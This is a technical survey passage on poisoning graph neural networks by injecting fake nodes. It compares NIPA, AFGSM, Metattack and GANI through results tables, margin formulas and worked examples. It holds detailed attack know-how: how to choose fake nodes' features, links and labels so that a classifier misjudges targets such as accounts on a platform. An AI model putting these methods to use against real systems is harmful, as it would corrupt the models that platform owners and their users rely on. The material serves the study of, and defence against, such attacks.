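Sun and colleagues tested NIPA on Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed, with a GCN as the victim model. They used injection rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with 80% of the nodes held out for testing.

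They compared NIPA with three simpler attacks, all of which give the fake nodes random labels:

- **Random injection** links a few fake nodes to one another, at the density of the original graph, and spends the rest of the budget on random links to real nodes. On Cora-ML at 1%, the expected number of links between fakes is less than one.
- **Preferential attachment** favours nodes that already have many links. The chance of choosing a node is proportional to its degree.
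- **The gradient attack** adapts the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), which picks links by how strongly each one affects the GCN's loss. It starts from a graph that preferential attachment has already poisoned, then adds and removes links of the fake nodes.

The table gives the victim's accuracy in per cent. The clean figures are 77.3% on Citeseer, 85.4% on Cora-ML and 85.6% on PubMed.

| Graph | Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
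|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Random | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| Citeseer | Preferential | 75.8 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| Citeseer | Gradient | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Citeseer | NIPA, random labels | 71.9 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 63.0 |
| Citeseer | NIPA | 70.1 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| Cora-ML | Random | 84.0 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Cora-ML | Preferential | 82.7 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Cora-ML | Gradient | 82.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
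| Cora-ML | NIPA, random labels | 80.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| Cora-ML | NIPA | 79.0 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 69.8 |
| PubMed | Random | 84.9 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| PubMed | Preferential | 84.9 | 84.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Gradient | 84.2 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| PubMed | NIPA, random labels | 84.1 | 81.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| PubMed | NIPA | 82.4 | 81.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 |

NIPA lowers the victim's accuracy the most in every column. On Cora-ML, accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points with 1% fake nodes and by 15.6 points with 10%, so ten times as many fake nodes do about two and a half times the damage. With about 2,248 test papers, that is roughly five extra errors per fake node at 1% and 1.2 at 10%.

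Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. On Cora-ML, accuracy under NIPA at 1% has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the five runs, while going from 1% to 2% lowers the average by only 0.6 points. Preferential attachment does less damage at 2% than at 1%, where its standard deviation is 4.9 points.

It is also unclear how much of NIPA's damage comes from shifted weights. According to the preprint, the fake nodes appear only during training. If Sun and colleagues removed them before testing, no fake neighbour could affect a prediction, and all the damage would come from the weights. However, their formal objective measures errors on the poisoned graph, with the fake nodes still in place. The two versions of the paper report the same scores, so the scores don't show whether the fake nodes were removed.

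### How much does careful design add?

Random injection involves no design, so it gives a baseline for the damage from simply adding fake nodes. On Cora-ML at 1%, it lowers the victim's accuracy by 1.4 points, about a fifth of NIPA's 6.4. At 10%, the drop is 9.7 points, over three fifths of NIPA's 15.6.

| Graph | Random injection's loss as a share of NIPA's, at 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 21% | 38% |
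| Cora-ML | 22% | 63% |
| PubMed | 20% | 52% |

Careful design therefore accounts for most of the damage when the budget is small. It accounts for a smaller share when the budget is large, probably because many fakes do harm wherever they are placed. At a 10% budget, labelled fakes make up half of the training labels on Cora-ML, and random injection assigns all of the fakes' labels at random. In absolute terms, though, NIPA's lead over random injection does not shrink as the budget grows, going from 5.0 to 5.8 points on Cora-ML and from 2.5 to 8.0 on PubMed.

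To measure how much the choice of labels contributes, Sun and colleagues ran a version of NIPA that gives the fake nodes random labels and optimises only their links. On Cora-ML at 1%, NIPA causes a loss of 6.4 points, of which 1.4 come from random injection, 3.6 from better links and 1.4 from better labels.

Choosing the labels adds little compared with the variation between runs, which is about 2 points for both versions in that test. But the full attack does better in all 12 combinations of graph and rate, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so choosing the labels probably helps a little. An attacker who cannot choose the labels well would still keep most of the effect. This conclusion does not cover an attacker who cannot get labelled fakes into the training set, because the fakes in both versions have labels.

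The random-label version also allows a fairer comparison with the gradient attack, which has random labels too. At 1%, the two are nearly equal on PubMed, and the gradient attack does slightly better on Citeseer. Reinforcement learning places links noticeably better only on Cora-ML, where its 1.6-point lead is smaller than the random-label version's standard deviation of 1.9 points. At 10%, reinforcement learning leads by 4 to 5 points on all three graphs. These results support placing links carefully at a small budget, but they are weak evidence that doing so requires reinforcement learning.

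### Fake-node degree and sparse graphs

NIPA does more damage when each fake node has more links, but Sun and colleagues raised the total number of links at the same time. On Cora-ML at 1%, the total rises from 84 to 280 when the average goes from three links per fake node to ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker with a fixed number of links should concentrate them on a few fake nodes. They stopped at ten because they don't consider heavily connected "celebrity" nodes an effective way to poison a graph.

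They also removed between 10% and 90% of the original links at random before the attack, and found that NIPA became more effective as the graph became sparser. They attribute this to real nodes being easier to influence when they have fewer neighbours.

The explanation may be incomplete, because the fake nodes lose links too. Sun and colleagues kept the fakes' average degree equal to the real nodes', so with 90% of Cora-ML's links gone, 28 fakes would have only about 16 links in total. Each node the attack reaches is easier to influence, but the attack directly reaches only about a tenth as many nodes. The fakes' labels may matter more in such a sparse graph, since they affect training even when the fakes have no links.

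### The cost of retraining for every reward

Each reward requires a newly trained surrogate. DeepRobust, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes a third-party version of NIPA that refits the GCN after every added link. One of the library's example scripts, *test nipa*, sets the number of episodes to 10,000. On Cora-ML at 1%, this would require about 1.6 million training runs, which would take nearly 19 days at one second each. At 10%, with 1,596 links per episode, the runs would take about six months.

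According to DeepRobust's documentation, its implementation of NIPA has not reproduced the published performance. This is weak evidence against NIPA because the implementation seems to be faulty. In *Issues related to graph injection attacks on NIPA*, a user points out that the code appears to pick its "injected" nodes from the original ones, and a maintainer agrees that there is a bug.

An attacker can avoid most of the computation by keeping the surrogate's weights fixed during the search. Fang and colleagues do this in their poisoning attack, but their surrogate is therefore never trained on the fake nodes. Later reinforcement-learning attacks, such as *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, are evasion attacks, where computing a reward only requires querying a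 trained model.

*Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (Dineen, Haque and Bielskas, 2021) still poisons the training data but uses less computation for retraining. The victim model classifies whole graphs rather than nodes. The data are artificial graphs of eight types, such as circles and stars, with 150 for training and 30 for testing. In each episode, the agent picks ten times from the training graphs, and each pick inserts a random group of ten nodes into the chosen graph. The agent decides which graph to poison but not where the new nodes attach.

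After each insertion, Dineen and colleagues start from the clean model's weights and train for one more epoch, a single pass through the training data. The clean model took 70 epochs, so computing each reward takes roughly a seventieth of a full training run. The reward is the size of the fall in accuracy. However, this briefly retrained model may behave differently from one that the owner trains from scratch on the poisoned data. The reward also uses the test graphs and their labels, which a real attacker would rarely have. There are only 30 test graphs, so a single error changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

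On average over ten runs, the agent did modestly better than random choice. Dineen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on graphs of 1,500 to 2,000 nodes, where ten extra nodes are less than 1% of the graph. The agent still did somewhat better than random choice, but both did far less damage than on the small graphs.

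## How can gradients design fake nodes that attack one target?

The Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method (AFGSM) is a poisoning attack that uses gradients to design fake nodes that attack one chosen node. Wang and colleagues introduced it as a more computationally efficient alternative to reinforcement learning and earlier gradient attacks. In their test on Citeseer, ten fake nodes with 20 links lowered a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 89.2% to 22.4%.

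A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. NIPA can test a link only by adding it and retraining a surrogate model. AFGSM trains its surrogate once, then uses a formula to estimate the effect of every possible feature and link.

### A linear formula for the target's score

AFGSM's surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which Zügner and colleagues had used in Nettack, their attack on existing links and features. Its class scores are

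$$S = \hat{A}^2XW.$$

The product $XW$ scores each node for each class from its own features, and $\hat{A}^2$ averages these scores over nodes up to two links away. AFGSM leaves out the softmax, which doesn't change the order of a node's scores.

The attacker wants to lower the target's margin, which is its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If $c$ is the true class and $c'$ is the leading wrong class, each word feature's contribution to the margin depends on the difference between its weights for the two classes, $u = W_c - W_{c'}$. It favours the true class if its value in $u$ is positive and the wrong class if that value is negative.

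A new link raises the degree of the real node it touches, which changes the GCN's weights around that node. AFGSM ignores this change. Suppose a fake node $f$ with features $x_f$ links directly to the target $t$, and perhaps to other nodes. The target's margin then changes from $m$ to

$$m' \approx m + \sum_{i \in N(f)} \frac{x_i \cdot u}{d_f\sqrt{d_t d_i}} + b\,(x_f \cdot u).$$

$N(f)$ is the set of real nodes that the fake links to, and each $d$ is a node's number of links plus one. The sum covers the features of these real nodes, which now reach the target through the fake. The last term covers the fake's own features, which reach the target with total weight

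$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_f d_t}}\left(\frac{1}{d_f} + \sum_{i \in N(f)} \frac{\tilde{A}_{it}}{d_i}\right).$$

For fixed links, the margin is linear in the fake paper's features. Adding word $j$ changes the margin by $b\,u_j$, regardless of the paper's other words. Since $b$ is positive, the sign of $u_j$ determines whether the word helps the attack. Exact degrees would change the size of $b$ but not its sign, so the approximation does not affect which words help. The approximation matters more for the links, because with exact degrees the effect of one link would depend partly on the others.

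Wang and colleagues argue that one fake node barely changes the degrees in a large graph. This holds for most nodes, but if the target has few links, a fake neighbor noticeably reduces the weight of the target's own features in its average. AFGSM updates the graph after each injection, so the errors from ignoring these changes do not build up over ten fake nodes.

### Choosing the words

Take a vocabulary of four words, with these surrogate weights:

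| Word | Weight for the true class | Weight for the wrong class | Difference, $u$ | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | True class |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | Wrong class |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | Wrong class |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Wrong class |

AFGSM keeps words 2, 3 and 4 as candidates and randomly samples the permitted number from them. If a fake paper may contain two words, the possible pairs have total differences of −3 (words 2 and 4), −2.2 (words 3 and 4) and −1.2 (words 2 and 3). Random sampling gives −2.1 on average, so always choosing words 2 and 4 would shift the margin more. However, sampling varies the fakes, which could make them harder to spot. *Devil's Hand* finds that giving all the fakes identical features does the most damage on networks whose users report their own data.

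The sample also has to meet the word-count limit and avoid word pairs absent from the original graph. If words 2 and 4 never occur in the same real paper, AFGSM has to pair one of them with word 3.

Nettack uses a stricter test, which allows a new word only if it often appears alongside the words a paper already has. A fake paper starts with no words, so Wang and colleagues could not apply that test directly. Their rule permits any pair of words that appears together in at least one real paper.

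### Ranking the links

To choose a fake node's links, AFGSM calculates how much each possible link would change the margin. Leaving out a positive factor common to all candidates, a link to real node $i$ contributes

$$g_i = \frac{x_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{d_f d_i}} + \frac{\tilde{A}_{it}\,(x_f \cdot u)}{d_i}.$$

AFGSM chooses the links with the lowest values. A node can rank well because its features favour the wrong class, or because it neighbours the target and gives the fake node's features another route to the target. In both cases, a node with fewer links is more useful.

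Suppose the fake paper contains words 2 and 4, so $x_f \cdot u = -3$. It has two links, one of which goes to the target, so $d_f = 3$. The attacker has three candidates for the other link:

| Candidate | Linked to the target? | $x_i \cdot u$ | $d_i$ | Contribution, $g_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −2 | 3 | −0.67 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 4 | 0.29 − 0.75 = −0.46 |
| C | No | −2 | 12 | −0.33 |

AFGSM picks paper A. Paper B ranks second, even though its own words favour the true class, because it passes the fake node's words on to the target. Paper C has the same feature score as A but too many links to have much influence.

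The full attack has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. Divide the total number of links at random among the fake nodes.
3. For one fake node, sample the features, choose the links and add the node to the graph.
4. Recalculate the link values on the new graph and repeat step 3 for the next fake node.

Wang and colleagues also tested AFGSM-ada, an adaptive version that retrains the surrogate after each injection. Retraining can change both the weights and the list of useful words.

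### Nettack, FGSM and Metattack

For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted three attacks on existing links and features so that they could change only those of fake nodes.

Nettack is a greedy search that calculates the surrogate's exact margin after each permitted change, makes the best change and repeats. Zügner and colleagues made this practical by showing that each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ can be updated in constant time, without recomputing the whole matrix.

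The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) instead ranks changes by their gradients, which describe the effect of a slight change rather than that of changing a whole link. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the real changes in the loss and found that the two often differed widely, sometimes even in sign. AFGSM has a related weakness in that its linear formula, which its gradients match, leaves out the change in degrees.

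Metattack is the attack by Zügner and Günnemann that differentiates through the steps of training. The result is called a meta-gradient. One step of gradient descent changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta_0},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The training loss depends on the graph, so $\theta_1$ does too.

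For example, suppose a model has one weight and scores a node by multiplying that weight by the node's averaged feature. The only labelled node has feature 1 and label 1, and its one neighbour is a fake with feature $g$. Their average is $a = (1+g)/2$, and the training loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta a - 1)^2$. If training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first step gives

$$\theta_1 = 0 - (0 \cdot a - 1)\,a = a = \frac{1+g}{2}.$$

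The target is elsewhere in the graph and has feature 1, so its score equals $\theta_1$. Changing the fake node's feature from 1 to −1 lowers the target's score from 1 to 0. An ordinary gradient, with the weights held fixed, is zero because the fake node is not near the target, but the meta-gradient is 1/2.

Zügner and Günnemann differentiate through 100 training steps, which requires storing the weights from every step and calculating second derivatives. They estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle a graph of about 20,000 nodes. Their attack aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph, so Wang and colleagues replaced its loss with the target's margin.

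### Adding the fakes together or one at a time

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of injecting the ten fake nodes. In one-time injection, the attacker adds all of them and then optimises their links and features together. In sequential injection, the attacker finishes one node before adding the next. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on the targets, so lower numbers indicate a stronger attack.

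| Attack | Citeseer, one-time | Citeseer, sequential | Cora, one-time | Cora, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 24.8 | 25.2 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| FGSM | 21.6 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 25.6 |
| Metattack | 10.4 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 24.8 |

FGSM does better with sequential injection and Metattack with one-time injection. Wang and colleagues suggest that limiting the links on each fake node stops FGSM from placing too many poor links on one node, while Metattack uses better information and benefits from more freedom. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

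The paper attributes Nettack's weaker results to a restricted search, since the fake nodes start with few links. But FGSM faces the same restriction and does better, so something else must explain the gap.

### The cost of each attack

AFGSM needs less computation than FGSM and Metattack mainly because it calculates one value for each possible link of a fake node, while they work with every pair of nodes in the graph. In the table below, $n$ is the number of nodes, $n_f$ the number of fake nodes, $\Delta$ the edge budget, $T$ the number of training steps and $N_t$ the number of nodes within two links of the target. The counts are rough estimates for Citeseer with ten fake nodes and 20 links, and they exclude the computation for choosing features and training the surrogate.

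| Attack | Cost of choosing links | Approximate count on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| AFGSM | $n_f\,n$ | 21,000 |
| Nettack | $\Delta\,n_f\,n\,N_t$ | 8 million if $N_t = 20$ |
| FGSM | $\Delta\,n^2$ | 89 million |
| Metattack | $\Delta\,T\,n^2$ | 9 billion if $T = 100$ |

The measured running times followed the same order. On parts of the DBLP citation network, Metattack took up to 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and could not handle more than 13,000 nodes. FGSM's limit on the same machine was about 30,000 nodes.

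On very large graphs, training the surrogate takes longer than the attack itself. AFGSM can reuse one trained surrogate for all targets, while AFGSM-ada has to train about ten per target, or roughly 500 for 50 targets.

### Accuracy on 50 targets

Wang and colleagues used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They chose 50 test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 30 at random. The fake nodes had no labels. After each attack, the researchers retrained the victim five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

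The table shows a GCN's accuracy on the targets, in per cent. These figures cannot be compared with accuracy on a whole graph, because the attacker designs a separate set of fake nodes for each target.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Random links and features | 77.2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Nettack | 24.8 | 32.4 | 26.8 | 15.2 |
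| FGSM | 15.6 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| FGSM, surrogate retrained | 11.2 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 11.6 |
| AFGSM | 22.4 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
| AFGSM-ada | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 13.6 |
| Metattack | 10.4 | 18.8 | Too large | Too large |

Carefully designed fake nodes lower accuracy much more than random ones. On Citeseer, random fake nodes lower it by 12 points, while AFGSM lowers it by 66.8 points. AFGSM-ada matches Metattack on this dataset, leaving about five of the 50 targets correctly classified.

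Whether AFGSM matches FGSM depends on the graph, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as similarly effective. AFGSM is weaker on Citeseer, where it leaves accuracy 6.8 points higher than FGSM does, with standard deviations of only about 2 points. On DBLP, AFGSM is slightly more effective.

The budget of ten fakes is per target. An attacker who wanted to change all 50 predictions on Citeseer with separate sets of fakes would need 500 fakes, equal to 24% of the original nodes. The method is therefore better suited to changing one account's risk level than to damaging a whole platform.

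The choice of targets may also make the attacks look stronger than they are. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that choosing targets by margin and at random can leave out nodes with many links, which are harder to attack.

Fake nodes designed against a GCN surrogate also lowered the accuracy of other models. On Citeseer, AFGSM-ada reduced the accuracy of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 80.4% to 12.8%. DeepWalk's accuracy fell less, from 73.6% to 48.4%, probably because it learns only from links and ignores the features that AFGSM designed.

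On the Reddit sample of about 150,000 posts, AFGSM lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random fake nodes left average accuracy unchanged. The budget grew with the target's degree. The attack chose only the fake nodes' links, because Reddit's features come from preprocessing that an attacker could not easily control. The result could be weaker because the attack did not design features, because the budget was different, or because of the graph itself.

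### Choosing only links, or avoiding the target

An attacker may not know how a platform turns a profile into features. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version of AFGSM that gives the fake nodes random features from the original graph and chooses only their links. This version still lowered accuracy on Citeseer and Cora, but much less than the full attack.

This differs from Zügner and colleagues' results with Nettack, where changing links had more effect than changing features. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely the attacker can choose features. Someone who edits an existing paper can change only a few words without attracting attention, but someone who adds a fake paper can choose all its words.

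The researchers also tested indirect attacks, in which the fakes are not allowed to link to the target. These also lowered accuracy, but less than direct attacks did. AFGSM's formula helps explain why. Without a direct link, a fake's features can reach the target only through one of the target's neighbours, and a neighbour with fewer links passes on more of their influence. Suppose the target and its neighbour both have $d = 4$ and the fake has $d = 3$. The fake's features reach the target with a weight of about 0.17 through a direct link, but only 0.07 through the neighbour.

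Nettack shows the same pattern when it edits existing nodes. On Cora-ML, a retrained GCN correctly classified only 1% of targets after direct attacks, compared with 67% after indirect ones.

### Why a fixed surrogate only approximates poisoning

Because AFGSM trains its surrogate on the clean graph, its formula captures contamination but not the shift in the victim's weights.

Retraining the surrogate reduces this gap. AFGSM-ada lowers accuracy by a further 12.0 points on Citeseer and 9.2 on Cora, but by 3.6 on DBLP and 2.0 on Pubmed. One likely reason is that Citeseer and Cora have only 211 and 249 training nodes, while DBLP and Pubmed have well over 1,000 each. Ten unlabelled fake nodes probably shift the weights less when the model has more training nodes.

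AFGSM-ada only partly solves the poisoning problem. Its weights reflect the fakes already in the graph, but its gradients leave out how the next fake will change those weights. Metattack includes that effect but has little or no advantage in these tests. When ten fakes are linked directly to a target, contamination may be enough to change most predictions.

Ignoring the shift in weights weakens an attack much more when the target is the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann tested a shortcut that takes gradients after training but treats the weights as independent of the graph. With 5% of Cora-ML's links changed, the shortcut raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to only 17.2%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%.

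In another of their experiments, Metattack did almost all its damage by changing the weights a model learns, an effect that a fixed surrogate leaves out. They used Metattack to change 25% of Cora-ML's links, then trained one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and tested both models on both graphs. The model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The model trained on the poisoned graph was only about 50% accurate, even on the clean graph.

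It is harder to tell from targeted attacks alone whether retraining makes an attack stronger. Ngo and colleagues used Nettack to change one link per target on Citeseer. A GCN misclassified 28.1% of the targets with fixed weights and 36.4% after retraining. However, they chose targets that the original model had classified correctly, and a newly trained model can make different mistakes even without an attack. In Wang and colleagues' test, victim models misclassified 10.8% of the Citeseer targets when the graph had no fake nodes.

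### Gradient-based poisoning in 2025 and 2026

*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the same two-level approach to data removal. An attacker adds fake nodes to a training graph and later asks the owner to delete them. Privacy law may require the owner to comply. The owner uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to remove the deleted nodes' influence without training a new model.

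The attacker chooses the fakes' features, links and labels so that this adjustment damages the model. The model should work normally before the deletion, and requests from genuine users should not trigger the damage. Zhang and colleagues optimise the fakes using a surrogate model, which also predicts the missing labels, and approximate unlearning with gradient updates. They report significant accuracy losses across several datasets and unlearning methods.

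Their attack targets all unlabelled nodes, so it is not a direct successor to AFGSM. It also relies entirely on shifted weights, because the fake nodes are no longer in the graph when the damage appears. Retraining from scratch on the cleaned graph would remove their influence, but the reason to use approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining.

Other recent injection attacks avoid surrogate gradients. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) uses queries to the victim model and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next based on past results. *PEANUT* (2026) attacks deployed models without training a surrogate or optimising step by step, but it needs access to the vectors the model produces for each node. An attacker who poisons the graph before the model is trained cannot query the model or read its outputs.

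Researchers have also improved meta-gradients outside graph learning. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates through the training process to design poisoned samples, and reports an attack ten times as effective as the previous best. These samples can change by small continuous amounts, unlike links in a graph, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

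## How can a genetic algorithm lower accuracy across a graph?

GANI, short for Global Attacks via Node Injection, is a poisoning attack that uses a genetic algorithm to choose the links of each fake node. A genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidate solutions and, over many rounds, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. It needs no gradients, so the attacker can score a set of links by how many nodes a surrogate model misclassifies.

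### Noisy features and equal degrees

Fang and colleagues wanted fake nodes that were harder to spot than those of earlier attacks. One of their complaints is about NIPA, which adds Gaussian noise to the average features of the real nodes. In Cora and Citeseer, a feature is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, so a noisy average is the wrong type of number. Features in Cora-ML and Pubmed are continuous, but the noise can push them out of the normal range. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* that the 99th percentile of Cora-ML's non-zero features is 0.42. Noise with variance 1 around a mean close to zero would make about half of a fake node's feature values negative and put another third above 0.42.

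Fang and colleagues also object to giving every fake node the same degree. On Cora, a 5% attack using the average degree would add 124 papers with exactly four links each. But the objection doesn't apply to NIPA or AFGSM, which both let the fake nodes' degrees vary.

### Building one fake node

GANI trains its surrogate on the clean graph and keeps the weights fixed from then on. The surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, the same type that AFGSM uses. The attack then works as follows:

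1. For each fake node, pick a real node at random and copy its degree, up to a cap of twice the average.
2. Take one fake node, assign it a random class and copy that class's most common features.
3. Remove the real nodes of that class from the list of possible neighbours, and shorten the list by testing one link at a time.
4. Use the genetic algorithm to find a good set of links from the list.
5. Add the fake node to the graph and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.

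Fang and colleagues used the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. Its average degree is 4.1, so no fake paper gets more than eight links. GANI most often draws degrees that are common in the real graph.

In step 2, GANI counts how many papers of the chosen class have each feature and keeps the features with the highest counts. It keeps as many as a real node has on average, which is about 18 words on Cora. On a graph with continuous features, it sets each feature to the average of the class's non-zero values. If four papers have the values 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the fake node gets 0.2, whereas including the zeros would give 0.1.

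The fake nodes have no labels in training, so the class assigned to a fake affects only its features and neighbours. A fake with the features of one class pulls its neighbours' averages towards that class. Linking it to papers already in that class would help the model, so step 3 rules out those links.

On Cora, removing one of the seven classes leaves each fake node about 2,130 possible neighbours on average. GANI tests a link to each and keeps the better half. There are still more than 50 billion ways to choose four neighbours from the remaining 1,065 papers. The genetic algorithm keeps 40 sets of links and runs for 100 rounds, so it scores only about 4,000 sets per fake node.

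### Ranking by errors and lost homophily

GANI ranks sets of links by how many test nodes the surrogate misclassifies after the fake node is added. By default, the attacker doesn't know the test nodes' true labels, so it uses the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph instead.

Many sets of links cause the same number of errors. In the 5% test on Cora, 124 fake papers caused about 126 extra errors among 1,988 test papers, or roughly one per fake paper. Most of the 40 sets for a given fake paper must therefore differ by an error or two at most, and many will tie. Fang and colleagues found that choosing at random among tied sets could make the attack unstable.

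They break ties by lost homophily. If a real node has $k$ neighbours and $s$ of them share its class, its homophily is $s/k$. A fake neighbour from another class raises $k$ by one and leaves $s$ unchanged, so the loss is

$$\frac{s}{k} - \frac{s}{k+1} = \frac{s}{k(k+1)}.$$

GANI adds up this loss over the real nodes in each set and ranks the set with the larger total higher. A node with one neighbour of its own class loses 0.5, while a node with nine such neighbours loses 0.1. The tie-break therefore favours nodes with few links, whose averages are also the easiest for a fake node to change. Unlike the error count, the tie-break can distinguish between sets that change no predictions, which helps the attacker choose links that a later fake node can build on.

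### One round of the search

Take a fake paper with two links. Five real papers are on its list, and all their neighbours share their class:

| Paper | Neighbours | Homophily lost if the fake links to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | 4 | 0.20 |
| D | 9 | 0.10 |
| E | 3 | 0.25 |

The search starts with two sets of links, {A, D} and {C, B}. Crossover swaps part of one set with part of the other. Exchanging the last paper in each gives {A, B} and {C, D}. Mutation then replaces a random link with a new one, here changing {C, D} to {C, E}. Crossover alone could not have produced {C, E}, because paper E was in neither original set.

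Suppose the surrogate makes two extra errors with {C, E} and one with each of the others:

| Set of links | Extra errors | Total homophily lost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C, E} | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| {A, D} | 1 | 0.60 | 3 |
| {C, B} | 1 | 0.53 | 4 |

{C, E} ranks highest despite lowering homophily the least, because errors take priority. The other three rank by how much they lower homophily. GANI chooses survivors by tournament selection, which compares small groups of sets and usually keeps the better ones. If only two sets survive here, they will probably be {C, E} and {A, B}, which then start the next round.

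In GANI's full search, each pair of sets has a 50% chance of crossover, and the mutation rate is 30%. Fang and colleagues chose these rates by trying different combinations.

### Why search instead of following gradients?

A gradient measures the effect of each link separately, but an attacker usually has to add several at once. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that two link changes can each lower a model's loss on their own but raise it together. A genetic algorithm avoids this problem by scoring the whole set of changes at once.

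Their own attack uses a genetic algorithm to add and remove links between existing nodes after training. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. In their comparison of measures for ranking candidates, accuracy worked better than the smoother losses that gradient attacks need. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worse because it can reward an attacker for pushing nodes the model already misclassifies further from the right answer.

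These results support counting errors, as GANI does, although EvA is an evasion attack and doesn't inject nodes. Ties are probably a bigger problem for GANI than for EvA, because each GANI candidate contains only the few links of one fake node, while each EvA candidate contains every change to the graph.

Genetic search does not automatically beat gradient methods. An earlier genetic attack on links was much weaker than gradient methods. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this weakness to its loss function and mutation method.

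### Accuracy with 5% fake nodes

Fang and colleagues tested GANI on five random splits of each graph, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They retrained the victim model on each poisoned graph. For comparison, they adapted five other attacks to global poisoning by node injection, which may have weakened some of them. The table gives a GCN's average accuracy in per cent.

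| Graph | Clean | Best adapted attack | GANI | GANI with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 | 81.0 (Metattack) | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.9 | 70.8 (Nettack) | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Cora-ML | 85.4 | 84.2 (TDGIA) | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Pubmed | 86.5 | 85.0 (Nettack) | 83.9 | 81.0 |

GANI lowers the GCN's accuracy the most on all four graphs, but its advantage varies. On Cora, the GCN loses 6.4 percentage points under GANI, compared with 2.6 under the best adapted attack. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it loses only about 2.6 points under GANI. The half-point lead over Nettack on Citeseer could be noise, since Fang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between splits.

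True labels help the attacker because the surrogate already misclassifies some test nodes on the clean graph. If the attacker treats the surrogate's predictions as correct, changing the prediction for one of these nodes counts as a new error, even when the new prediction is right. Knowing the true labels increases the drop in the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed from 2.6 points to 5.5.

Fang and colleagues also attacked SGC, a simplified GCN with the same form as the surrogate. They state that GANI performs best against SGC, as one would expect when the surrogate and victim match. But SGC loses less accuracy than the GCN on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML. On Citeseer, the adapted version of G-NIA lowers SGC's accuracy to 70.1%, while GANI lowers it only to 70.5%.

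On Cora-ML with 5% fake nodes, Sun and colleagues found that NIPA lowered a GCN's accuracy by 10.8 points, while Fang and colleagues found that GANI lowered it by 4.5. Fang and colleagues did not test NIPA because it had no official code. The two attacks also work under different limits, since NIPA's fake nodes have labels and unrestricted features. Even random injection lowered the GCN's accuracy by 3.4 points in Sun and colleagues' test, but by only 0.4 in Fang and colleagues'. GANI's tighter limits therefore probably explain much of the difference.

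### How much do the links contribute?

To separate the effects of links and features, Fang and colleagues replaced one or both with random choices. The GCN's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Links | Features | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 83.0 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Random | Copied from a class | 83.0 | 72.3 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Genetic search | Random | 79.5 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
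| Genetic search | Copied from a class | 77.3 | 70.3 | 80.8 | 83.9 |

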